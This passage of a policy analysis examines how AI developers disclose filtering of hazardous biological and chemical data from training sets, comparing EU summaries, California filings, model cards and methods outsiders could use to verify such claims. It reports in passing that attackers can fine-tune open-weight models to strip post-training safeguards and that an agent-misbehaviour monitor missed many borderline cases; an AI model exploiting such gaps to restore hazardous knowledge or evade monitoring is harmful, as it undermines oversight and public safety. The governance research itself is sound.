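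The first weeks of enforcement seem to have prompted one company to fill out its form more fully, but none of the revised or later filings among the ten is more specific about hazardous data.

### Empty boxes

None of the developers described a hazardous-data filter in section 3.3, the optional field for other information on data processing. OpenAI and Meta wrote "N/A", Anthropic wrote "Not applicable", and Google and xAI left it blank. Microsoft replaced the open question with two yes/no questions that aren't in the Commission's template. One asks whether the dataset contains information about groups of consumers, and Microsoft answered no. The other asks whether anyone cleaned or modified the dataset before training, and Microsoft answered yes, as almost any developer of a large model would.

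A developer that answers "not applicable" may still have done more to its data. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in section 3.3, although it describes deduplication, quality filtering and safety filtering, all forms of data processing, a few pages earlier in the same document. The answer can only mean that OpenAI chose not to add anything in that section.

In the July Grok filing, the part of section 2.1 on smaller public datasets was blank. In the August filing, SpacexAI wrote there that it had filtered such datasets for safety before training Grok 4.5, which was already on the market. If that is true, the filtering took place before the July filing, so the blank field did not mean the datasets were unfiltered.

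Anthropic's researchers published their weapons-filtering experiment in 2025, so the company knows how to build such a filter. Its summary for Opus 5 mentions only illegal content. This evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic applied a weapons filter to all of the model's training data, some of it, or none.

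## Do developers say more about hazardous-data filtering in other documents?

OpenAI says more about hazardous-data filtering for some of its models. In the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released on 5 August 2025, the company states that it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. But gpt-oss is one of the 46 models for which the AI Accountability Lab could find no public summary. OpenAI is much vaguer about its newer models, as is Anthropic about Claude.

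### The gpt-oss model card

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from GPT-4o. Later in the card, OpenAI adds that it removed "certain harmful data" on those four subjects.

This is a filtering claim about a released product, not a research result. It gives the training stage and names the subject, which none of the ten EU filings does.

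To find the method, a reader has to go to the documentation for the older model, the 2024 *GPT-4o System Card*. There, OpenAI says it used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool that detects harmful content, to filter out data that could contribute to harmful content or "information hazards". Its examples include CBRN, along with child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence.

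The filter that gpt-oss inherited was therefore more than a year old, and OpenAI had built it for a model that runs only on servers the company controls. The change of setting matters, though the filter's age may not matter much. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI explains that most effective safety work happens after pre-training, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context, and calls filtering "an additional layer of defense". With an open-weight model, an attacker can remove the safeguards added after pre-training, and OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that it can't add safeguards or revoke access once the model is released. So gpt-oss depended more on the filter than GPT-4o had.

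A third document, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes another measure. The paper, by OpenAI staff, reports that the company "downsampled" several biology datasets, using roughly half of each. Downsampling reduces the number of harmless documents as well as the dangerous ones that a filter tries to pick out.

### Did the measures change the model?

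Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the effect of filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that gets similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They disabled refusals in both models so that refusals would not hide their capabilities, and found that the biology scores of gpt-oss were "not off trend". They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also see a possible consolation, which is that an attacker may not gain much by adding some biology data back if halving it made so little difference.

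It is candid of a company to publish this result about its own safeguard, but the result is weaker evidence against filtering than it sounds. Wallace and colleagues describe it as a finding about filtering, yet the difference they identify between the two models' data is the downsampling. They don't say whether o4-mini had a CBRN filter too. If it did, the comparison doesn't test that filter. Halving a very large amount of biology data also still leaves a lot of it, whereas O'Brien and his co-authors got their results by removing nearly everything that looked hazardous. The two models also differ in other ways that could mask an effect.

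In the model card, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from other developers. On most biology evaluations, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. If filtering had removed a great deal of knowledge from gpt-oss, it should have scored lower than the others. The comparison is rough, though, because the other developers may also have filtered their data or trained less capable models.

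The filter doesn't seem to have done much damage to the gpt-oss models' performance on lawful medical questions. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic conversations about health, the larger model nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time.

### A model card but no public summary

The AI Accountability Lab still listed gpt-oss as missing a summary on 2 December 2026, almost 16 months after the model's release. OpenAI released it three days after the duty to publish began, so the longer deadline for older models doesn't apply. The open-source exemption doesn't cover the summary either.

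The larger model was trained with enough computation to exceed the Commission's threshold. OpenAI reports that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so even at a tenth of that speed the total would be about 7.6 × 10^23 operations, more than seven times the threshold.

If OpenAI had filed the missing summary in the same words as its later ones, it would have written that it filtered the text for "quality and safety", which might not have told a biosecurity researcher much. But the template also calls for a link to the model card, which would have led the researcher to the sentence about biosecurity.

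### OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss. In the training data section of the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI says it uses the Moderation API and safety classifiers to help prevent the use of "harmful or sensitive content". The only example it gives is explicit material, such as sexual content involving a minor.

The wording had changed slightly by April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) no longer mentions the Moderation API, and it describes the classifiers as helping to "prevent or reduce" the use of such content. "Reduce" is more accurate, since no filter catches everything. The card keeps the same example and the same general sentence about "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks".

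"Harmful or sensitive content" is broader than the illegal content in section 3.2 of the EU template, and it could easily include weapons-related biology. OpenAI plainly thought so in 2024, when it put CBRN on a similar list. But the 2026 passage leaves this unclear, and someone who had read only that card would think first of abuse images.

There are two plausible explanations for the change. OpenAI may filter all its models in much the same way but mention biology only for open-weight models, where outsiders worry most about it. Or it may leave more biology in its closed models, where it can monitor users, refuse requests and sell the models' scientific ability to laboratories. The o4-mini comparison gives the second explanation some support, because OpenAI's own staff report that o4-mini, a closed model, did not get the same downsampling as the open model. The comparison doesn't cover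 other kinds of filtering or other closed models.

### Research and products at Anthropic

Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) appeared nine days after OpenAI released gpt-oss. In it, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI says of data filtering at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She treats OpenAI's remarks on gpt-oss and GPT-4o as hints that it may filter hazardous data.

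Five days later, Anthropic published the experiment by Chen and colleagues, with more detail about its filter than any of the product documents discussed here. But that detail concerns models trained for a study, so it doesn't show that Anthropic used the same filter for any Claude model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has one sentence on filtering in its account of the training data. It says the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" throughout the training process. "Classification" might refer to a weapons classifier like the one in the experiment, or to software that recognises spam. Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic responded by limiting access to selected partners who would use it for defence, which is an alternative to removing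 the knowledge from the model.

Anthropic also publishes a policy on how it trains its models and handles personal data. A paragraph in the policy headed "Gathering and filtering training material" covers where the material comes from and the personal information in it, but doesn't describe any filter.

Other remarks are easy to mistake for filtering claims. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that any cybersecurity skill the model has probably comes from its general abilities "rather than targeted training". This means that Anthropic, unlike Microsoft with its cyber model, didn't set out to teach the subject, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic removed any data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar remark in *Claude Opus 5*, his commentary on that model's system card, where he attributes some of the model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biological threats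 to "avoiding relevant training". That is his paraphrase, and it too could refer to exercises that Anthropic never added rather than data it filtered out.

As the companies describe them in these documents, their safety frameworks don't commit them to filtering hazardous data. Anthropic writes in its account of the filtering experiment that its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to limiting the spread of harmful information by its models. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework commits it to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both commitments are to a result, which a company could achieve by filtering its data, training the model to refuse or blocking users.

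### California's broader question

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish information about their training data. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the 12 items they must cover. The ninth is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose.

For a reader interested in hazardous data, this question is more useful than section 3.2 of the EU template because it isn't restricted to illegal content. A developer that had removed lawful virology papers would have to answer yes, and a full account of why it removed them would include safety. The law also covers systems released to Californians on or after 1 January 2022, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. That includes GPT-4o, whereas the EU doesn't require a summary for a model of that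 age until August 2027.

The law requires only a "high-level summary", a phrase it doesn't define, and the law firm Davis+Gilbert points out that the law's text sets no specific penalty or means of enforcement.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in about 300 words. It has a single, general sentence on cleaning, in which OpenAI says it uses a variety of techniques to process its datasets "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". A separate sentence mentions steps to reduce personal information.

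OpenAI discloses less on its California page than it tells European readers, who at least learn that it filters for "safety". The page isn't false, since OpenAI surely does process data to make its models more accurate. But the law requires developers to state the purpose of the cleaning, and OpenAI left out one it had already made public. In the gpt-oss card, it gives the purpose of its CBRN filter as "to improve the safety of the model".

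Anthropic's disclosure is longer and goes through the items one by one. Goodwin reports that it describes tools for obscuring sensitive data and training methods that reduce the personal information in the model's answers. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, suspects that Claude wrote the document, based on its style and an AI-text detector. More usefully, he complains that Anthropic avoids the interesting questions, including what steps it takes to filter its data. He would like to know whether the models learned from virology or research on biological threats. On this evidence, Anthropic discloses no more about hazardous data in California than in the EU.

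Johnston partly blames the law, which doesn't require developers to say whether the data contain information about biological weapons or how they filtered it. He is right that developers don't have to describe their filtering method. The ninth item does cover the purpose, but a developer that cleans its data for many reasons can mention only one.

Companies may also resist saying more. Goodwin counts data cleaning among the trade secrets in a developer's "secret recipe", a metaphor the AI Office also used. xAI has sued California's attorney general, arguing in part that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets.

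Both sets of disclosures tend to refer readers to the system cards. OpenAI's California page ends with a reference to them, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), its EU filing for Claude Opus 5, links to them. Anthropic's California document also refers to them for the dates of data collection, but Johnston couldn't find those dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. On filtering, these references lead only to the sentences quoted above.

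### Which of the seven facts are public?

The table shows how many of the seven facts needed to judge a filter appear in these statements. The gpt-oss column combines the model card, the GPT-4o card and the paper by Wallace and colleagues. The other two columns draw on the companies' descriptions of their training data.

| Fact | OpenAI: gpt-oss | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview |
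|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as hazardous | Subject only: CBRN, especially biosecurity | "Harmful or sensitive content", with sexual material as the example | Not given |
| Method | Moderation API and safety classifiers, reused from GPT-4o | Safety classifiers | "Classification" |
| Training stages covered | Pre-training | Not given | "Throughout the training process" |
| Amount removed | Not given for the filter; about half of several biology datasets left out | Not given | Not given |
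| Error rates | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Routes by which material could return | Web browsing and retraining by attackers | Data from users mentioned, but not as a route | Synthetic data mentioned, but not as a route |
| Effect on the trained model | Rough comparison with o4-mini | Not given | Not given |

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and does not show what Google, Meta and Microsoft publish outside their EU filings. The passage on filtering in Google's Gemini 3 Pro model card does not name a larger number of hazardous subjects than Google's EU filing does.

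Even for gpt-oss, the answers lack detail on the most important points. "Hazardous biosecurity knowledge" could mean a few hundred papers on enhancing viruses or most of modern virology, and without an amount the reader can't tell which. The best answer in the column is about retraining. OpenAI simulated an attack by training the model on biology, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. Outside experts reviewed this test, but not the filter, and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11.

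No column gives an error rate, although OpenAI publishes such figures for other classifiers. In the GPT-5.5 card, it reports the recall of a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by AI agents. The monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of the cases in two test sets, but only 69% of 63 borderline cases from OpenAI's own records. So OpenAI can measure recall and will publish an unflattering result, at least for a tool it uses internally.

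## Can outsiders check a filtering claim from a public summary?

An outsider can't check a filtering claim from the summary alone, because a developer can publish the same summary whether it removes most of its hazardous data or none. Other tests work best when the developer has released the model's parameters or its training data.

### Two companies with the same summary

The companies and figures in this example are invented. Northlab and Southlab each start with the same 15 trillion tokens of text, of which 0.02%, or 3 billion tokens, are hazardous. Northlab runs a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, both measured in tokens. Southlab doesn't filter hazardous data at all. Northlab's filter removes:

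- Hazardous text: 3 billion × 0.95 = 2.85 billion tokens
- Harmless text: 14,997 billion × 0.01 ≈ 150 billion tokens
- In total: about 153 billion tokens

Northlab therefore trains on 150 million hazardous tokens and Southlab on 3 billion, 20 times as many. The summaries don't show the difference:

| | Northlab | Southlab |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tokens used in training (not in the summary) | 150 million | 3 billion |
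| Size band for text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Approximate size, if given | 15 trillion tokens (14.85 trillion, rounded) | 15 trillion tokens |
| Large public dataset | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Domains scraped | The largest 10% | Can be the same list |

The lists of domains can match because Northlab's filter removes only about 1% of the text, which barely changes the ranking of most websites. A specialist virology site might lose enough pages to drop off Northlab's list. But a reader would need an unfiltered list to notice that the site was missing, and Northlab doesn't publish one.

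If Northlab also reported that it had removed 153 billion tokens, readers still could not judge the filter. About 98% of the removed text was harmless. A company that deleted 1% of the same data at random would remove nearly as much, 150 billion tokens, but would leave 2.97 billion hazardous tokens in place.

### What a summary can still do

A summary can contradict a claim about a whole source. If a company said it trained on no scientific papers but its summary named a large collection of them, one of the two would be wrong. Companies rarely make such broad claims about hazardous data. They are more likely to say they removed dangerous documents from their sources, which is consistent with a summary that names a source known to contain such documents. Providers may leave out how they filtered a dataset, so a summary that names Common Crawl without describing any selection gives readers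 a reason to ask about filtering but doesn't prove the claim false.

Outsiders can more easily find errors in a more detailed summary. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of open-data models, is one of the fullest. It introduces its list of large datasets by stating that the institute filtered them for toxicity, among other things. It adds that the institute treated datasets reused from the first Apertus the same way as before, and refers readers to that model's technical report. But a footnote in the report, *Apertus* (2025), states that the developers did not apply the toxicity filter to code, mathematics or two educational datasets. At least four of the six datasets that both versions share fall under those exceptions.

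This is probably loose wording, since the filing's separate entry for one of the educational datasets mentions only the removal of personal information and of sites that had opted out. Still, an outsider can show that the general statement is too broad by comparing the filing with a second document. That is possible only because the institute was specific enough in both for a conflict to appear.

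A summary is also a dated public statement, so people can use it to hold the developer to account if later evidence contradicts it. This works only if the statement is specific enough to be proved false. In its filing of 17 July 2026, the Swiss institute writes that it removes toxic documents before training and names the type of classifier it uses. A leaked dataset or a former employee could contradict that. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" classifiers, which would still be true if evidence showed that it used none.

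Summaries are perhaps most useful for directing further questions. When a company names a public dataset, researchers can examine it and estimate how much harmful material the company started with. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to classify 3 million web pages from Common Crawl and two cleaned-up datasets derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. The model classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, including 0.82% for illegal activities. The overall figures for C4 and FineWeb were 2.11% and 3.9%.

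These figures describe the data before a developer filters it, and "toxic" in that study mostly means sexual content. But they would let a journalist or regulator ask a company that names FineWeb what it did about the toxic content in it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that lists of contents cannot make companies accountable unless the companies also explain how and why they chose and processed the data. This applies especially to filtering, because a list of contents doesn't include the documents that were removed.

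### Asking the model

Researchers can also test directly what a model has learned. A low score may reflect filtering, but the model may instead have been too weak to learn the subject, or may have learned it and misinterpreted the question. A refusal reveals even less about filtering, because it may come from training the model to refuse or from separate software that blocks the question before it reaches the model.

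Developers can also suppress knowledge that a model has already learned. O'Brien and his co-authors compared their filtered models with models trained by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The circuit-breaking models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions about biology, but the filtered models scored slightly lower in a harder format that didn't show the options side by side. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told which models had never learned the material.

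The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models that relied on it answered the biology questions again. The filtered models' scores did not change. A training run of the same length took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a university group could afford the test.

The test needs access to the model's parameters, however, so outsiders can't run it on most commercial models. They could run it on gpt-oss, about which OpenAI has made an explicit filtering claim. If harmless training sharply raised its biology scores, that would suggest the model had the knowledge all along. It would not prove this, because Maiwald and his co-authors found that harmless training partly restored a missing ability even in a protein model trained on filtered data.

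A correct answer shows that the model, or the product built around it, can supply that fact. The model may have guessed, used clues in the wording of the options, looked the answer up or worked it out from harmless material. Or it may have learned the fact from a document the filter missed. Northlab's filter left 150 million hazardous tokens, roughly the length of 1,500 novels, so its model would probably answer some hazardous questions correctly even though Northlab's claim to have filtered its data is true.

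Many correct answers are stronger evidence, particularly if the testers turn off web search and don't give the model answer choices. They would refute a claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but not the weaker claim that the developer filtered its data. They would still suggest that the filter had little effect.

A single score from a multiple-choice test is weak evidence for or against a filtering claim, because the format of the test can change the result. When O'Brien and his co-authors tampered with the filtered models' internal activity, the models did much better on multiple-choice questions but not in the harder format. The researchers suspect that the tampering had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

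### Was this document in the training data?

A membership inference test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than other text, so the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each token. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so the stronger tests compare the model with reference models, which are similar models that did not train on the text.

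In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, which gave these tests unusually favourable conditions. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random document from the training data above a random one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model and was 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion parameters.

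A later experiment came closer to how a developer trains a real product. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The institute's own version of the model had trained on the same data without the inserted documents, so it was a nearly perfect reference model, better than any that an outsider testing a commercial model would have.

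For documents that the model had seen once, the test's AUC was 0.767. When the researchers set the test to wrongly flag no more than 1% of unseen documents, it detected only 3.8% of those that had been in training. A negative result is therefore almost no evidence that a document was excluded. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that a hazardous paper was in a model's training data should lower that estimate only to about 49% after a negative result.

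If an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a document was in the training data, a positive test result would raise her estimate to 79%. If she starts with a lower estimate, the same result would leave her less confident. When Banaei and colleagues assumed that only 0.2% of the screened documents had been in training, more than 99 of every 100 documents the test flagged were false alarms.

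Documents are easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. With eight copies of each paper, the same test caught about 79% of papers from arXiv, a website where scientists share their work, although this estimate rests on only about 100 pairs. Outsiders might therefore find it easier to show that a filter missed a widely copied document than a rare one, even though the rare one may be more dangerous.

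Testing a whole collection works much better, because small differences add up. Banaei and his co-authors needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A biosecurity researcher could, in principle, gather several dozen papers that a filter should have removed and test them together.

An outsider would need similar papers known to be absent from the model's training data, and a good reference model. With only an earlier published version of the same model as a reference, the number of pairs rose from 13 to 87. Without any reference model, the tests were close to guessing. For a closed commercial model, the obvious choice is papers published after its training ended, but newer papers differ in subject and style, so the test could detect a paper's date instead of its presence in the data.

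Training on related papers causes another problem. Banaei and his co-authors found that training a model on some arXiv papers also made it better at predicting arXiv papers they had never inserted. This shift was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of having seen a particular paper. It makes it harder for a novelist to prove that a company used her book. It could be useful to a biosecurity researcher, who cares less about one paper than about whether the model learned from that kind of paper. But training on harmless biology papers might produce the same shift, so the researcher still wouldn't know whether the filter had worked.

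Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue more fundamentally, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, that the tests' false positive rates are unknowable for large commercial models. To prove that a model trained on a text, the tester must show that the result would be very unlikely if it hadn't. That requires knowing how the same model would behave without the text, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out.

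They recommend planting evidence in advance. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it. Later, the publisher could check how probable a model considers that number compared with the other billion possibilities. If the real number ranked among the top 1,000, the odds of that happening by chance would be at most one in a million:

- False positive rate ≤ 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

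A virology journal could mark its articles in this way, and a hit would prove that at least one marked article had escaped the filter. A miss would not prove that the filter had removed the articles, because the crawler might never have visited the journal, or the model might not have memorized a number that it was trained on only once. Zhang and colleagues also endorse watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in text) and getting a model to recite long passages. These methods can also prove that a text was in the training data, but they cannot confirm a filtering claim, which would require proof that the text was absent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a model did not train on a given dataset as a task for future research.

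### Can cryptography prove what a model learned from?

Cryptography could in theory provide the proof that a public summary lacks. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that it trained a model on particular data. They wanted such a procedure to show whether a developer had used specific harmful sources. Their own version requires the developer to show the verifier its data, model and code, so it would suit an inspector better than the public.

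Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that disclosure by letting someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the data that went into it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that works in two stages. The developer first commits to its training data and model by publishing a kind of cryptographic seal that it can't later change, and proves that the data produced the model. Auditors can then ask for the result of a calculation on the sealed material. For hazardous data, they might ask how many documents a biology classifier would flag.

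The obstacle is the time a proof takes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. The stage of OLMo's training that Banaei and his co-authors repeated had 23,852 steps. At 15 minutes each, proving them would take about 248 days, and a step for a language model of OLMo's size would surely take longer. *zkLLMPoT* describes proving the full training of a large language model as impractical with current techniques.

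A faster proof covers a finished model's test score. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the model scored. Proving the main parts of the calculation took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This would stop a company from committing to one model and testing a safer one. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, so a low score would still have the same possible explanations as before.

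*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers proofs of fine-tuning, a smaller job than full training, warns that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". Even a perfect proof that a classifier found no hazardous documents would not show that there were none, because the classifier could be wrong. *No Safe Dose* makes the same point about image generators, where "0%" unsafe pictures in a training set means only that the labelling program flagged none.

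### Rerunning the Apertus filter

With an open-data model, outsiders can inspect the training data directly. In its filing for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss institute links to its main datasets and to much of the code that prepared them. Under section 3.2, on illegal content, the filing describes a classifier that detects toxic text. The technical report on the first Apertus gives the details, including a clear definition of what the filter targets and how much it removes. These are two of the seven facts needed to judge a filter, and no large developer gives either in its filing.

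An outsider could check the toxicity filter in four steps:

1. Download one of the source datasets, such as FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages.
2. Run the published classifiers, which give each document a toxicity score.
3. Remove the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language, as the developers did, and compare the result with the published training data.
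4. Search the remaining documents for toxic material that the filter missed, and the removed ones for harmless material.

The fourth step would yield error rates, which the developers' description of the filter doesn't include. These rates matter because the filter removes 5% of the documents in each language, whether 1% or 10% of them are toxic. In many languages, it must therefore either delete harmless text or leave toxic text behind. The developers don't explain why they chose 5%, which is the kind of omission that Orr complains about.

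The same method would work for hazardous data, although rare material is hard to find by random sampling. If a random sample of *n* documents contains no hazardous ones, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3 ÷ *n*. If the documents in the invented example were all the same length, the auditor would have to read 15,000 without finding a hazardous one to show that the share was below Southlab's 0.02%. Showing that it was below about 0.001%, the level Northlab reached, would mean reading 300,000, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

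In practice, an outside auditor would narrow the search, for example by running the biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* on the Apertus data and reading what it flagged. The audit would then miss any hazardous text that the filter missed.

Some of the material for such an audit is still missing. In July the institute described the code that prepares pre-training and post-training text for version 1.5 as "soon to come". It linked to the version 1 code instead and said the differences were mainly technical. It also promised to publish all the datasets it had modified. Until it does, an outsider can reproduce the old filter but can't confirm exactly what the new models were trained on.

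The institute also ticked "yes" for synthetic data and for web crawling but left out the details the template asks for on both. Readers can't tell from the form which AI models generated the synthetic text, or whether those models could have introduced hazardous information into it. The AI Accountability Lab grades the filing B+ for transparency, compared with an A for the first Apertus, and these omissions may partly explain the lower grade.

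### Toxicity is not hazard

Even a perfect check of the Apertus filter would reveal little about hazardous data, because the filter is designed to detect toxicity. The developers trained it on examples labelled for five kinds of toxicity: bias based on race or origin, bias based on gender or sexuality, religious bias, bias based on ability, and violence and abuse. The filter could therefore keep a paper on how to make a virus more transmissible, which contains none of these, and remove a page of racist insults that would be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

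The filter also skips the data most likely to contain hazardous science. The developers of the first Apertus exempted FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, because another program had already selected its pages for educational value. Selecting for educational value is a reasonable way to avoid insults, but a detailed lesson on dangerous chemistry could score very well. The institute writes in its answer to section 3.2 that quality classifiers "further help to reduce problematic content", which is probably true of spam and abuse.

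The institute doesn't claim to have filtered out weapons-related knowledge, so none of this contradicts its claims. Because its data are open, outsiders can see that it used a toxicity filter but not a hazardous-data filter. They can't learn as much from OpenAI's phrase "filtered for quality and safety".

### Pleias, SmolLM3 and Nemotron

Other developers with open data also do well in the AI Accountability Lab's grading, though not all equally well:

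| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias: Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Pleias: Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative: Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face: SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA: Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| NVIDIA: Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | C+ | C+ |

For someone testing a filtering claim, the grades matter less than what she can download.

Pleias and Hugging Face have released material that outsiders could use for such a test. Pleias published the labelled examples that the Apertus developers used to train most of their toxicity classifiers, so a researcher could see what the classifiers were trained to flag. Hugging Face published FineWeb-2 and several of the other datasets used for Apertus. Searching those datasets is therefore useful for more than one model, provided the researcher accounts for each developer's own filtering.

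NVIDIA has released only some of the training data for its Nemotron models, including a large set of web pages and a set of computer code that the Swiss institute used for Apertus 1.5. Outsiders can search both sets for hazardous material. If they found some, they would have good evidence against a claim that NVIDIA had removed it from those sets or from its training data as a whole. Finding none wouldn't confirm the claim about the whole, because the material could still be in data that NVIDIA kept private.

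### Who has searched the open data?

The closest thing to an audit for hazardous data is a search engine that Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues describe in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025). It covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus. The team built the index on a Swiss supercomputer and describes it as nearly twice the size of the largest earlier one. The engine allows inexact matches, so it can find documents despite misspellings or different word endings. The team searched for abusive language in several languages and for 17 terms related to chemical weapons.

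They counted how often each term appeared because earlier research suggests that a model's memory of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. The count shows where to look but doesn't measure hazard. Some of the 17 substances have common industrial uses, and a safety leaflet, a history book and a recipe might all mention the same one. Someone would have to read the documents, or run a good classifier on them, to learn how many would help an attacker.

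Much of the text in the index never went through the toxicity filter, including FineWeb-Edu, which makes up 4.8 trillion of the index's 8.6 trillion tokens. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues argue that careful analysis and selection of training data is the only reliable way to make a language model safe, but they acknowledge that even fully open data are "all but inscrutable" to most researchers because of their size.

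A smaller audit shows what outsiders can measure once they have the data. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb-2. Several of the document groups the agent found were adult spam. The Apertus toxicity filter would not have removed them, because Slovak isn't among the nine languages it covered.

The researchers also checked how well FineWeb-2's makers had removed personal information. In their sample, 3.74% of documents contained a marker showing that the makers had replaced something such as an email address, and only 0.009% still contained a real email address. No outsider could produce such figures from any of the ten large developers' filings. Measuring the removal of hazardous biology would be harder, because a simple program that recognises email addresses can't recognise dangerous ideas.

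For version 1.5 of Apertus, the Swiss institute added a large collection of educational, scientific and technical PDFs. The index does not cover these documents because the developers did not use them for the first version.

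## Can the AI Office see what the public summary leaves out?

The AI Office can see much more than the public can, but mostly only on request. The AI Act requires most providers to keep a confidential file describing how they filtered their training data, and to hand it over if the AI Office demands it. Press and law-firm accounts of the AI Office's first formal requests mention copyright, missing summaries and security, but not hazardous-data filtering.

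### What the AI Office checks in a summary

In paragraph 26 of the notice, the European Commission says the AI Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template "correctly". The same paragraph rules out a work-by-work assessment and any check on "whether specific content has been used or not".

Suppose a provider writes in section 3.2 that it removes terrorist content with a classifier. "Correctly" could mean only that the provider put a relevant answer in the right box. It could also mean that the answer is true because the classifier exists and the provider ran it on this model's data.

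The notice as a whole suggests that the AI Office can check whether a provider's answers are true. Under paragraph 25, providers are expected to report accurately and in good faith, which would mean little if the AI Office had to accept false answers. Paragraph 26 gives the AI Office all its enforcement powers under the Act for this purpose, and it would hardly need them just to check that every field was filled in. To find out whether a classifier ran, officials need the provider's records but don't have to search for a particular work.

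It is less clear whether the AI Office could test how well the classifier worked. Searching the training data for a known terrorist manual would mean checking whether specific content had been used, which paragraph 26 seems to exclude. But that paragraph cites the narrower Recital 108 of the Act, which says the AI Office should not assess training data work by work for copyright compliance. A search for terrorist manuals is not a copyright check, so the Commission could probably permit one without contradicting the Act.

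Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that their grading framework could help the Commission judge whether developers fill in the form in good faith. It would reveal vague or missing answers, but it would reveal a false answer only if another part of the summary contradicted it.

Even a thorough check of section 3.2 would reveal little about hazardous data. The template doesn't ask about weapons filters, so a provider that leaves its filter out hasn't given a false answer. The duty to be accurate matters more for what providers volunteer. It covers everything in the summary, including the statements by OpenAI and xAI that they filtered text for "quality and safety", so the AI Office could ask either company what "safety" meant. But the duty also gives cautious providers a reason to leave the optional fields blank.

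### The confidential file

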